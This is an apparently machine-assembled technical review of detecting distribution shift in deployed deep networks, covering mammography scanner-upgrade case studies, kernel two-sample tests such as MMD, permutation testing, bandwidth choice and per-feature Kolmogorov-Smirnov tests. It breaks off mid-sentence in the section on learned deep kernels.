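# Detecting distribution shift in deep networks with kernel tests, uncertainty and calibration

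## Kinds of distribution shift and what a monitor can observe

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and validate a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Deep neural networks, which compute predictions through many learned layers, are exposed to it because they return a prediction for any input, however unfamiliar. Engineers can watch for shift in three main ways. They can compare new inputs, or the network's internal representations of them, with older ones using a statistical test such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples. They can track how uncertain the predictions are, using measures such as predictive entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers. They can also check whether the network's confidence still matches how often it is right, using expected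 calibration error (ECE) to measure the gap. Each method compares a recent window, the latest batch of inputs to the deployed model, with a reference window, a sample gathered under conditions in which the model is known to work. A monitor is a statistic computed on the recent window, together with a rule for when it raises an alarm.

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial cancer-detection network on 55,916 past breast screening examinations from Scotland, all made on five X-ray units of the same make and model. The network gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a threshold means the woman should be recalled for further tests. Partway through the period, the software on four of the units was upgraded from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The network would have recalled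 between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, although the network itself had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate showed no similar jump, at 3.8% to 6.9% a month before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it. De Vries and colleagues traced the change to the software upgrade by reading the image headers.

Replacing the scanner altogether can have the same effect. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a mammography network on scanners from three manufacturers that were not used in its development. The network still ranked cancers above healthy images well, but its fixed threshold no longer gave the intended balance between catching cancers and clearing healthy women. The problem also arises between models from the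 same manufacturer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one.

### Four kinds of shift

Let X be an input and Y its correct label, and let P and Q be their joint distributions in the reference window and the recent window. Any joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes from P to Q.

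In covariate shift, the inputs change, Q(X) ≠ P(X), but the relation of labels to inputs stays fixed, Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). The scanner upgrade is an example, since it changed the pixels but not the women's health. Another, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. However, if the new scanner produces images unlike any from the old one, the reference data cannot show what P(Y|X) was for those images. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap. In that case, no amount of reference data can check the assumption that labels still relate to inputs as before.

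In label shift, the class frequencies change, Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but the appearance of each class does not, Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). In medicine this is called prevalence shift, and it occurs when, for example, a clinic starts to serve a population with twice the cancer rate. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference from covariate shift subtle. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) fixed, while label shift can change it. Suppose a certain appearance is 20 times as common in breasts with cancer as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a woman whose image has that appearance has a 17% chance of cancer if the cancer rate is 1%, and a 29% chance if the rate is 2%.

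Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now tends to have a different label. If an eye-screening program lowers the grade of diabetic eye disease at which it refers patients, some photographs once labeled "no referral" are now labeled "referral". The change is a pure concept shift if P(X) stays the same, as it would here if the program kept screening the same patients.

Subgroup shift changes the shares of subpopulations already in the reference data, while the distribution within each group stays the same. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) gives the example of a product developed on a heterogeneous population and then used mainly in hospitals where some ethnicities are over-represented. Researchers often classify subgroup shift as covariate shift, as *Automatic dataset shift identification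 to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) does. This is correct if the image reveals the group, or if the relation between image and diagnosis is the same in every group. If two groups look alike to the network but have different rates of illness, a change in their shares changes P(Y|X) and may leave P(X) almost unchanged.

Real deployments usually involve more than one kind of shift. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children, whose performance fell steeply when its developers ran it on live cases before any clinical use. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), a larger share had the obstruction on the right side (42%, compared with 36%), and the images looked different even after identical preprocessing. Adding age and side as inputs improved performance only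 slightly.

### What is available, and when

When the network makes a prediction, a hospital has the input (including whatever the image header records about the machine), the network's representation of that input (the vector of activations in, usually, the last hidden layer), and the output probabilities. The network computes the last two from the input by a fixed rule, so if the distribution of outputs has changed, the distribution of inputs must have changed too. But the distribution of inputs can change without changing the distribution of outputs, because many different inputs lead to the same output. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that it is easy to construct input shifts that disappear in any such compressed description, though they suspect that these are rare when no adversary is involved.

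*STUDD* (2021) observes that in many real applications labels may arrive late, in part or never. Breast screening has all three problems. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which of 115,973 women had cancer, because a tumor that screening misses is found only between rounds or at the next round three years later. Cancers found at the screening visit are confirmed within months, but these early labels come only from women whom someone chose to recall, so they exclude any cancer that everyone missed. They are also few, with 73 cancers among 9,266 women in the live part of the study.

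The system's own recall rate, by contrast, was available from the start, and the team in effect used it as a very simple monitor of the network's outputs. About two weeks into live use, the rate was 11.3% and 12.3% at the two screening services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and the team adjusted the threshold.

### Why unlabeled data cannot reveal a pure concept shift

A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes but the input distribution stays the same, Q(X) = P(X). Let T be any statistic computed from a recent window of n inputs. The distribution of T depends only on the rule for computing it and on the distribution of the inputs, so the shift leaves it unchanged. Any alarm rule based on T therefore goes off exactly as often after the shift as before. If a monitor raises a false alarm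 in 5% of weeks without a shift, it will still raise an alarm in 5% of weeks after every label has flipped.

The argument holds for any T, however elaborate. Representations, output probabilities and entropies are all functions of the inputs, and so is the result of retraining a second network on the recent window. Labels from the reference window do not help, since they predate the change. Running several monitors together does not help either, because their combined output is still a statistic of the inputs. Detecting a change in P(Y|X) requires either labels from the new period or an assumption that ties changes in P(Y|X) to changes in P(X).

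Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this argument experimentally in *When to Trust a PFN*, using a monitor for a network that makes predictions from tables of data. On ten datasets, they created a pure concept shift by permuting the class labels of the recent batch while leaving its inputs unchanged, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance. On nine of the datasets, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, a forest-cover dataset, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, which they traced to a sampling procedure that had slightly disturbed the inputs.

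The same experiment included a label shift, which gave nearly the reverse result. Changing the class proportions barely affected accuracy, yet the monitor scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of the ten datasets. This follows from the definitions, because P(X) is the sum over classes of P(Y)P(X|Y), so new class frequencies give a new mixture of inputs. On two datasets whose classes have heavily overlapping inputs, the mixture changed little and the monitor scored 0.57 and 0.58. Detection thus tracked the change in P(X) and had almost no relation to the loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used only two random seeds, but the pattern is clear enough that it doesn't depend much on precise measurement.

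*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a similar test, in which pure concept shift produced exactly zero change in every label-free metric. This result was almost guaranteed because the inputs were held fixed, so it is better read as a check on the software than as new evidence. How much this limitation matters in practice depends on how often concept shifts are pure. When the inputs shift as well, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls mixture drift, a label-free monitor can detect the change in P(X) but not that the relationship between inputs and labels has also changed.

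### The two-sample test

Most monitors that work without labels use some form of two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that both windows come from the same distribution, P(X) = Q(X). The test computes a statistic that tends to be large when the windows differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, commonly 0.05. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and power is the probability of an alarm when a given shift is present.

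Suppose that a screening network has long recalled 10% of women, over a reference window so large that the figure counts as exact. The recent window holds 100 women, and the statistic is the number recalled. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces 16 or more recalls in 4.0% of such windows, so a rule that raises an alarm at 16 has a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. A window with 18 recalls has a p-value of 0.010. Now let the true recall rate rise to 15%. The rule raises an alarm with probability 0.43, which is its power against this shift: more often than not, it misses. With a window of 400 women and an alarm at 51 recalls, the false-alarm rate is 4.4% and the power climbs to 0.91. (When the reference window is small as well, the test has to allow for chance in both samples.)

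*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* applied a two-sample test to a network that reads chest radiographs. With no drift, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that identical conditions would produce a difference at least that large 41% of the time. After a switch to another manufacturer's equipment, it was below 0.001. A small p-value is evidence of a change but does not measure its size, because a large enough window makes even a trivial difference significant.

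Often there is no formula for the distribution of the test statistic under the null hypothesis. Engineers can then compute the statistic on batches known to be good and raise an alarm when its value on the recent batch is more extreme than on nearly all of them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that with K such batches and a level of 0.05, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05 + 1/(K+1), or about 7% for the 50 batches they used. The proof requires batches without shift to be interchangeable, and live data may not meet that condition. Kelly's group, for example, saw marked week-to-week variation in who came for screening.

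A monitor's ability to detect shift depends strongly on its window size, the number of inputs it tests at once. Rabanser and colleagues applied many artificial shifts to two standard sets of small images. One of the tests they ran was black-box shift detection (BBSD), a two-sample test on the model's output probabilities. Averaged over all the shifts, BBSD detected 19% of them from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Label shifts, made by removing some of the images of one class, were much harder to detect, and BBSD caught 7% of them from 100 images and 40% from 1,000.

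*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) explains that larger windows are more stable than small ones but react more slowly. When change is gradual, a large window also mixes the conditions it is supposed to separate. In the paper's example, the mean of a quantity rises gradually from 0 to 10. If the record is cut in half, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5, half the total change. The paper concludes that an alarm shows, at best, that two chosen stretches of data differ. That seems right, though this limitation matters less when the reference window comes from a validation study with known results than when it is simply last month's data.

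### Populations and single inputs

A two-sample test checks whether one group of inputs differs from another, while outlier detection checks whether a single input is unusual, and the two can give completely different results. About 14% of the women in Kelly's retrospective data were attending for the first time. If a clinic invited a new age group, that share might rise to 40%. Each of these mammograms would be ordinary, with thousands like it in the reference window. An outlier detector that flags the strangest 1% of images among first attenders and the strangest 1% among returning women would still flag 1% of the total. But a recent window of 200 women would contain about 80 first attenders, compared with the 28 expected at the reference rate, a difference of more than ten standard deviations.

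An outlier detector can easily catch one ruined image among 1,000 good ones, but a test on the whole window can miss it because it barely changes the window's statistics. Rabanser and colleagues found that, from 100 images, BBSD detected 64% of shifts that altered every image but only 25% of those that altered one image in ten. They suggest outlier detection for such cases. Detecting shift in a batch and detecting a single outlier also require different definitions of "normal". As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a batch is normal if its inputs come from the reference distribution. Judging a single input requires drawing a boundary around the normal region, and its position is arbitrary.

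A hypothetical classifier with two subgroups of inputs is enough to work through such shifts by hand. In its reference window, 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard. The classifier predicts each easy input with confidence 0.95 and each hard input with confidence 0.60. Its accuracy in each subgroup exactly equals its confidence, so its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88.

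## Maximum mean discrepancy as a test for shift

The recall-rate monitor tracks only one average per window, the share of women recalled. If a new scanner made the network recall more young women and fewer older ones, that share could stay at 10% and the monitor would miss the change. MMD compares two samples on the averages of a very large class of functions and takes the largest difference. The standard account is *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012).

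### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel is a function k(x,y) that scores how similar two inputs are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x,y) = exp(−‖x−y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x−y‖ is the distance between the two inputs and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical inputs score 1, inputs one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and inputs three bandwidths apart score 0.01. Here x and y can be raw images or the network's representations of them.

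The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function μ_P(t) = E k(x,t), the average similarity between a point t and inputs drawn from P. For a finite window, it is the average of kernel bumps, one centered on each input. MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q.

To say what "distance" means here, we need the class of functions. It contains every weighted sum of bumps, f(t) = Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ,t), with any centers zᵢ and any weights aᵢ, along with the limits of such sums. The squared size of f is ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ,zⱼ). (A valid kernel is one for which this double sum is never negative.) MMD considers only functions of size at most 1:

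MMD(P,Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of [E f(x) − E f(y)] = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖,

with x from P and y from Q. Without the limit on size, multiplying f by a large number would make the difference as large as one liked. The limit also excludes very jagged functions, which would find a difference between any two finite samples.

The witness function, which attains the maximum, is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t). It is positive where reference inputs are more common and negative where recent inputs are. Gretton and colleagues illustrate it with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance, so comparing those two statistics would not reveal a difference. The witness function is negative at the center and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more probability, and positive in between.

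Multiplying out ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² gives a second form, which needs only similarities between pairs:

MMD²(P,Q) = E k(x,x′) + E k(y,y′) − 2 E k(x,y),

where x′ and y′ are further independent draws from P and Q. This is the average similarity within the reference distribution, plus the average similarity within the recent one, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

Some kernels cannot tell certain distributions apart. With k(x,y) = xy on real numbers, MMD is the difference between the two means, and a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that share a mean and a variance. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/σ), are both characteristic. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) explains that a characteristic kernel guarantees identification but not power, so a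 test on finite windows can still miss a difference between P and Q.

MMD depends on the share of inputs that a shift affects. Suppose a share ε of the recent inputs comes from another distribution R, while the rest still come from P. The recent mean embedding is then (1−ε)μ_P + εμ_R, so MMD(P,Q) = ε × MMD(P,R). If a change affects one input in ten, the squared MMD is a hundredth of what it would be if every input were affected. Similarly, if the share of hard inputs in the hypothetical classifier rises from 20% to 50%, MMD is 0.30 times the distance between the easy and hard subgroups.

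### Estimating MMD from two windows

With m reference inputs and n recent ones, averages over pairs replace the expectations:

MMD²_u = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ,xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ,yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ,yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each input to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel and would push the estimate upward. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true squared MMD. The estimate can therefore be negative, and often is when there is no shift.

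Take the reference window {0, 1}, the recent window {2, 3} and the kernel exp(−(x−y)²/2), whose bandwidth is 1. Points at distance 1 have similarity 0.607, points at distance 2 have 0.135, and points at distance 3 have 0.011. Each window has one pair, with similarity 0.607. The four pairs that cross between the windows have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77. (Including self-similarities would give 1.16.)

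### The permutation test

To judge whether 0.77 is large, we need to know what the estimate does when nothing has changed. In that case the labels "reference" and "recent" are arbitrary, and every way of splitting the four points into two pairs was equally likely. There are six:

| Treated as reference | Treated as recent | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.769 |
| 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0.769 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 2 | −0.124 |
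| 1, 2 | 0, 3 | −0.124 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | −0.645 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 2 | −0.645 |

The p-value is the share of splits whose estimate is at least as large as the observed one, here 2/6 = 1/3. This is the minimum with two points per side, because swapping the two windows leaves the estimate unchanged, so the observed split always ties with its swapped version. Even {0, 1} against {1000, 1001} gives 1/3. Three points per side allow 20 splits and a minimum p-value of 2/20 = 0.1. Four per side allow 70 splits and a minimum of 2/70 ≈ 0.029, so four is the smallest equal window size at which the test can reject the hypothesis of no shift at the 0.05 level.

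Two windows of 100 inputs each can be pooled and split again in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways, so in practice a program draws splits at random. It shuffles the pooled inputs, treats the first m as the reference window and the rest as the recent window, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this w times. If b of the shuffled estimates are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b+1)/(w+1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) derives this formula. The added 1 counts the actual split, which is one of the possible splits. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Many software packages use b/w instead and can return a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this is impossible for a permutation test.

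A permutation threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for windows of any size, as *Compress Then Test* (2023) notes, provided that the pooled inputs are interchangeable when nothing has changed. A mammogram usually consists of four images of the same woman, which resemble each other more than images of different women do. A program that shuffled single images would split up these sets, underestimate how much the estimates vary when there is no shift, and raise too many alarms. It should keep each woman's images together when it shuffles.

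### The estimate with and without a shift

Without a shift, the estimate averages zero, and its fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in each window. With a shift, the estimate is centered on the true squared MMD, and its fluctuations typically shrink only as 1/√n. Gretton and colleagues simulated both cases. When they drew two samples of 50 from the same Gaussian distribution, the estimates lay roughly between −0.04 and 0.1. When they drew samples of 100 from each of two Laplace distributions, one with more than four times the standard deviation of the other, the estimates lay roughly between 0.05 and 0.4.

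The alarm threshold depends on how much the MMD estimate fluctuates when there is no shift, so it falls toward zero as the windows grow. The estimate under a shift does not, so any fixed shift with a positive MMD will eventually trigger the alarm, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) shows. The smaller the squared MMD, the larger the windows must be. A change in one input in ten has a hundredth of the squared MMD of the same change in all of them, so detecting it takes windows about a hundred times as large.

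No test can guarantee a given power at a fixed window size without assumptions about the shift. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction in which Q picks at random from a stored list of 10,000 inputs drawn from P. Q is very different from P because it can only produce inputs on the list. But a window of 100 inputs from Q has a 0.61 probability of containing no repeats, and such a window is indistinguishable from a fresh sample from P.

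The no-shift distribution of the estimate depends on P and on the kernel, so there is no single table of thresholds. Gretton and colleagues derived a threshold that holds for every distribution, but it is extremely conservative. For a Gaussian kernel, 50 inputs per window and a level of 0.05, it is 0.98, about ten times the largest values in their no-shift simulation. They also tried to distinguish healthy from tumor tissue by gene activity, using 25 samples at a time. The test never found the difference with the universal threshold, but missed it in only 1% of trials with a threshold from resampling the pooled data. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) modifies the statistic so that, without a shift, it approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, which makes shuffling unnecessary.

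### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth determines which differences the test can detect. In the four-point example, a bandwidth of 0.1 makes every similarity between different points practically zero, and the estimate is practically zero too. A bandwidth of 10 makes every similarity larger than 0.95, and the estimate drops to 0.034. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) describes both extremes as losing all the relevant information in the data.

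The usual compromise is the median rule, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the pooled windows. The six distances in the example are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so σ is 1.5 and the estimate is 0.72. Shuffling the labels does not change the pooled distances, so the permutation test remains valid. Trying several bandwidths and keeping the one with the lowest p-value would make the test invalid, because each extra bandwidth adds another chance of a false alarm. Definitions of the rule also vary. Two inputs at the median distance score 0.61, 0.37 or 0.14 depending on the convention, so two programs that use the median rule may run noticeably different tests.

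A very small bandwidth is a problem because only inputs that nearly coincide count as similar, and high-dimensional windows of ordinary size contain few such pairs. A small estimate isn't a problem in itself, because the threshold shrinks too. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) shows that as the bandwidth σ becomes very large, the squared MMD approaches the squared difference between the two means divided by σ². The estimate of 0.034 at σ = 10 fits this, since the unbiased estimate of the squared difference in means is 3.5, and 3.5/100 = 0.035. With a wide enough bandwidth, MMD therefore becomes a comparison of means and loses most of its advantage over simpler tests.

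Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured how much this matters on the representations of real networks. They drew two separate samples of 780 inputs, altered one of them in a known way, ran a permutation test at the 0.05 level, and repeated this 20 times. One alteration moved every point in the same direction. Another rotated the cloud of points around its mean, which changes how the features vary together but not their averages or their total spread. They chose the strengths so that the rotation displaced the distribution at least as far as the mean shift did. For a network that represents written music, the detections were:

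| σ² as a multiple of the median squared distance | Mean shifts detected | Rotations detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.02 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| 0.05 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.2 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 1 (the median rule) | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Under the median rule, the test detected the rotation only once in 20 tries, the rate expected from false alarms alone. It detected every shift in the mean and every uniform contraction of the cloud. Results for two audio networks were much the same. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) also found the median bandwidth too wide, in a related test of whether two distributions differ by more than a tolerance. That test's power was 0.33 at the median bandwidth and 0.90 at three tenths of it.

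A narrower bandwidth does not always solve the problem, though. On the representations of an image network, the best single Gaussian bandwidth that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried detected the rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. A kernel that measures distance by summing absolute differences over the features detected it in all 20 runs. The median rule's kernel needed larger samples: it detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 780 images per sample, and in all of a smaller number of runs with 10,000 or more. They also tested MMDAgg, which combines many kernels and bandwidths while controlling the overall false-alarm rate. It detected at least 90% of the rotations on every network, but took about 16 times the computing time of a single kernel. That seems acceptable for a monitor that runs once a day. Another option is to learn the kernel from data set aside for the purpose.

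### Power in high dimension

MMD tests can lose power as the number of dimensions grows, which matters here because the last hidden layer of an image network often has hundreds or thousands of activations. For some time researchers believed that MMD coped well with high dimensions, partly because its estimation error does not grow with them. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that this was a mistake, because the MMD itself can shrink faster than the error.

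Simulations had also seemed to show that the test keeps its power as the dimension grows. Reddi and colleagues traced this to the choice of shift. In one of Gretton's simulations, the mean moved by the same amount in every coordinate, so the total shift grew with the dimension and the problem got easier. Reddi and colleagues proposed keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant instead. This is a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. For Gaussian data, keeping it constant means moving the mean in only one coordinate, regardless of the dimension. Power then fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

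Their formula for MMD, together with Gretton's formula for the variance of the estimate, shows why. Let every coordinate have standard deviation 1, let one mean move by 1, use the median rule, and take 100 inputs per window:

| Dimensions | True squared MMD | Standard deviation of the estimate with no shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0026 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.0030 | 0.00086 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00027 | 1.1 |

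The noise also falls, but only with the square root of the dimension. The test almost always detects the shift at ten dimensions but misses it more than half the time at a thousand. Fixing the bandwidth at 1 does far worse, because the squared MMD is then below 10⁻²⁴ at 100 dimensions. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) similarly reports poor power against mean shifts when the bandwidth grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension, which is roughly how fast the median distance grows. But even for mean shifts, the median rule is not always the best choice. Reddi and colleagues got more power from larger bandwidths for Laplace data with a Laplace kernel.

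Whether this applies to a deployed network depends on the shift. A scanner upgrade probably changes many activations at once and so resembles Gretton's easier simulation, while a change in one uncommon finding may resemble the harder one. The number of activations is also a poor guide, because activations are correlated and the data may vary in only a few directions. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski calculated an effective dimension that accounts for this correlation. The median rule detected the rotation in all 20 runs on a network with an effective dimension of 11, but in only 4 runs on a reduced set of image features with an effective dimension of 13. A practical approach is to apply the kinds of shift that matter to stored reference data and count how many the test detects.

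### Computing cost and random Fourier features

The estimate requires the similarity of every pair of inputs, so its computation time grows with the square of the window size. Two windows of 1,000 inputs have about 2 million pairs, while two windows of 100,000 have about 20 billion, whose similarities would take some 80 gigabytes to store. Gretton and colleagues offer a version that uses each input only once, in a sequence of separate pairs. Its computation time grows in proportion to the window size and it needs almost no memory, but its estimate is noisier, so it needs more data for the same power.

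Random Fourier features keep more of the information. When a kernel depends only on the difference x − y, it equals the average of cos(ω·(x−y)) over randomly drawn frequencies ω. For the Gaussian kernel, these frequencies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each dimension. Because cos(a−b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, each frequency gives two features of an input, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). The program draws R frequencies, computes the 2R features of each input and averages them over each window. The squared distance between the two lists of averages, divided by R, approximates the squared MMD with self-similarities included. The amount of computation is proportional to (m+n)R instead of (m+n)². The program can compute the reference window's 2R averages once and keep them.

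In the four-point example, take ω = 1. The cosine and sine features average 0.770 and 0.421 over {0, 1}, and −0.703 and 0.525 over {2, 3}. The squared distance is 2.18, and averaging over many random frequencies brings it down to 1.16, the value found earlier with self-similarities. But at ω = 2π, every whole number has cosine 1 and sine 0, so the two windows have identical features. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, prove that, for any fixed number of features, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test detects hardly more often than it raises false alarms, no matter how much data is used. Letting the number of features grow with the window, however slowly, removes this defect. For sufficiently smooth distributions, the right number of features gives the same rate of detection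 as the full test in less than quadratic time.

The loss in practice seems modest. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) used the approximation in a refined kernel test and found only a minor reduction in power in most of its experiments. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) applied it to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. Using 200 random frequencies or features per row and a computing cluster, they compared each batch of about 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows in 2.7 seconds. The exact test took 36 seconds on samples of only 3,000 rows, with 200 shuffles.

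They altered an artificial label in some batches and included that label among the tested columns, so the test could respond to a change in how the label related to the other columns. When the alteration was strong, the approximate test flagged 80% of the altered batches. When it changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, even millions of rows were not enough to detect it reliably.

### Testing one dimension at a time

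A simpler approach is to test each feature separately. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single variable. Let F_P(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_Q(z) the same share for recent values. The test statistic is the largest gap between them, D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|. For reference values {0, 1} and recent values {2, 3}, D is 1, its highest possible value, because all the reference values and none of the recent ones are at or below 1. If the data are continuous and nothing has changed, D has the same distribution whatever P is, so a standard formula gives the p-value without any shuffling. Gretton and colleagues point out that D is also a maximum mean discrepancy, taken over functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1.

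Running the test on each of 20 independent features at the 0.05 level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, K, so the monitor raises an alarm only if a feature has a p-value below 0.05/K. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances, which is K × 0.05/K = 0.05. This holds however strongly the features are correlated. Rabanser and colleagues used per-feature tests with this correction as a simple baseline against MMD, and note that less conservative corrections typically require assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

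The Bonferroni correction reduces this test's power moderately. With 1,000 inputs per window, a single feature needs a gap of 0.061 to reach the 0.05 level. With 768 features, the correction lowers the level for each to 0.000065, which raises the required gap to 0.102. Detecting the 0.061 gap at this stricter level would require windows about 2.8 times as large.

A more serious weakness is that separate tests cannot detect changes in how features vary together. Suppose two features are either both 0 or both 1 in the reference data, half the time each, and in the recent data one is always 0 when the other is 1. Each feature is still 0 half the time, so both gaps are zero and the separate tests cannot detect the change with any amount of data. The squared MMD with bandwidth 1 is 0.155, which a test on moderately sized windows would easily detect. Pullu and colleagues found the same contrast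 on 20 artificial data streams in which only the relation between features and label changed, again with the label among the tested columns. MMD detected the change in all five families of streams, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests missed it entirely in two.

Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests can need much less data than MMD to detect changes that show up in single features. When Pullu and colleagues added random noise to every image in two standard datasets, the median p-value fell below 0.05 with 50 images for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, but only with 1,000 for MMD. This is probably because many pixels in one of the datasets, which shows handwritten digits, are exactly black in nearly every image. Slight noise drastically changes the distribution of such a pixel but barely changes the distance between two whole images.

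This sensitivity can also cause false alarms. The Trendyol table contained columns that behave like identification numbers, whose values differed between the reference rows and all later batches. Since one shifted column is enough for an alarm, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised one for every batch, altered or not. The exact MMD test with a permutation threshold did little better, raising alarms for 98% of the unaltered batches. Only the approximate MMD test had a threshold based on batches without injected changes, and it raised false alarms for 3%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because some batches were used both to set the threshold and to measure false alarms. The permutation test was still working correctly. It checks whether two windows come from exactly the same distribution, and in live data they often do not, even when nothing of interest has changed.

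## Learned kernels, classifiers and the choice of representation

With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two inputs depends only on the distance between them. This is a handicap when the difference between two distributions varies across the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* with an artificial dataset called Blob. Both distributions consist of nine clusters of points with the same centers. The clusters are all round in the first distribution, but most are stretched along one of two diagonals in the second. A kernel suited to this difference would have to treat points as similar along different directions in different clusters, which no Gaussian kernel does.

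### The deep kernel

Liu and colleagues build a more flexible kernel from a neural network φ, which turns each input into a list of features:

k(x,y) = [(1−ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x,y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Two inputs have a high similarity only if both the inputs and their features are close. For example, with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the similarity is 0.8 if the features are identical and 0.08 if they are far apart. Because ε is above zero, the kernel stays characteristic even if φ is trained badly. The factor q also keeps the similarity between very distant inputs low, even if the network gives them nearly the same features.

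Training adjusts the network, the two bandwidths and ε to maximize the ratio

J = MMD² / σ,

where σ describes the noise in the estimate. With a shift present and n inputs per window, the estimate of MMD² has a standard deviation of about σ/√n. The test raises an alarm when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r, which approaches a constant as the windows grow. Since the estimate is roughly normal around the true MMD² in large windows,

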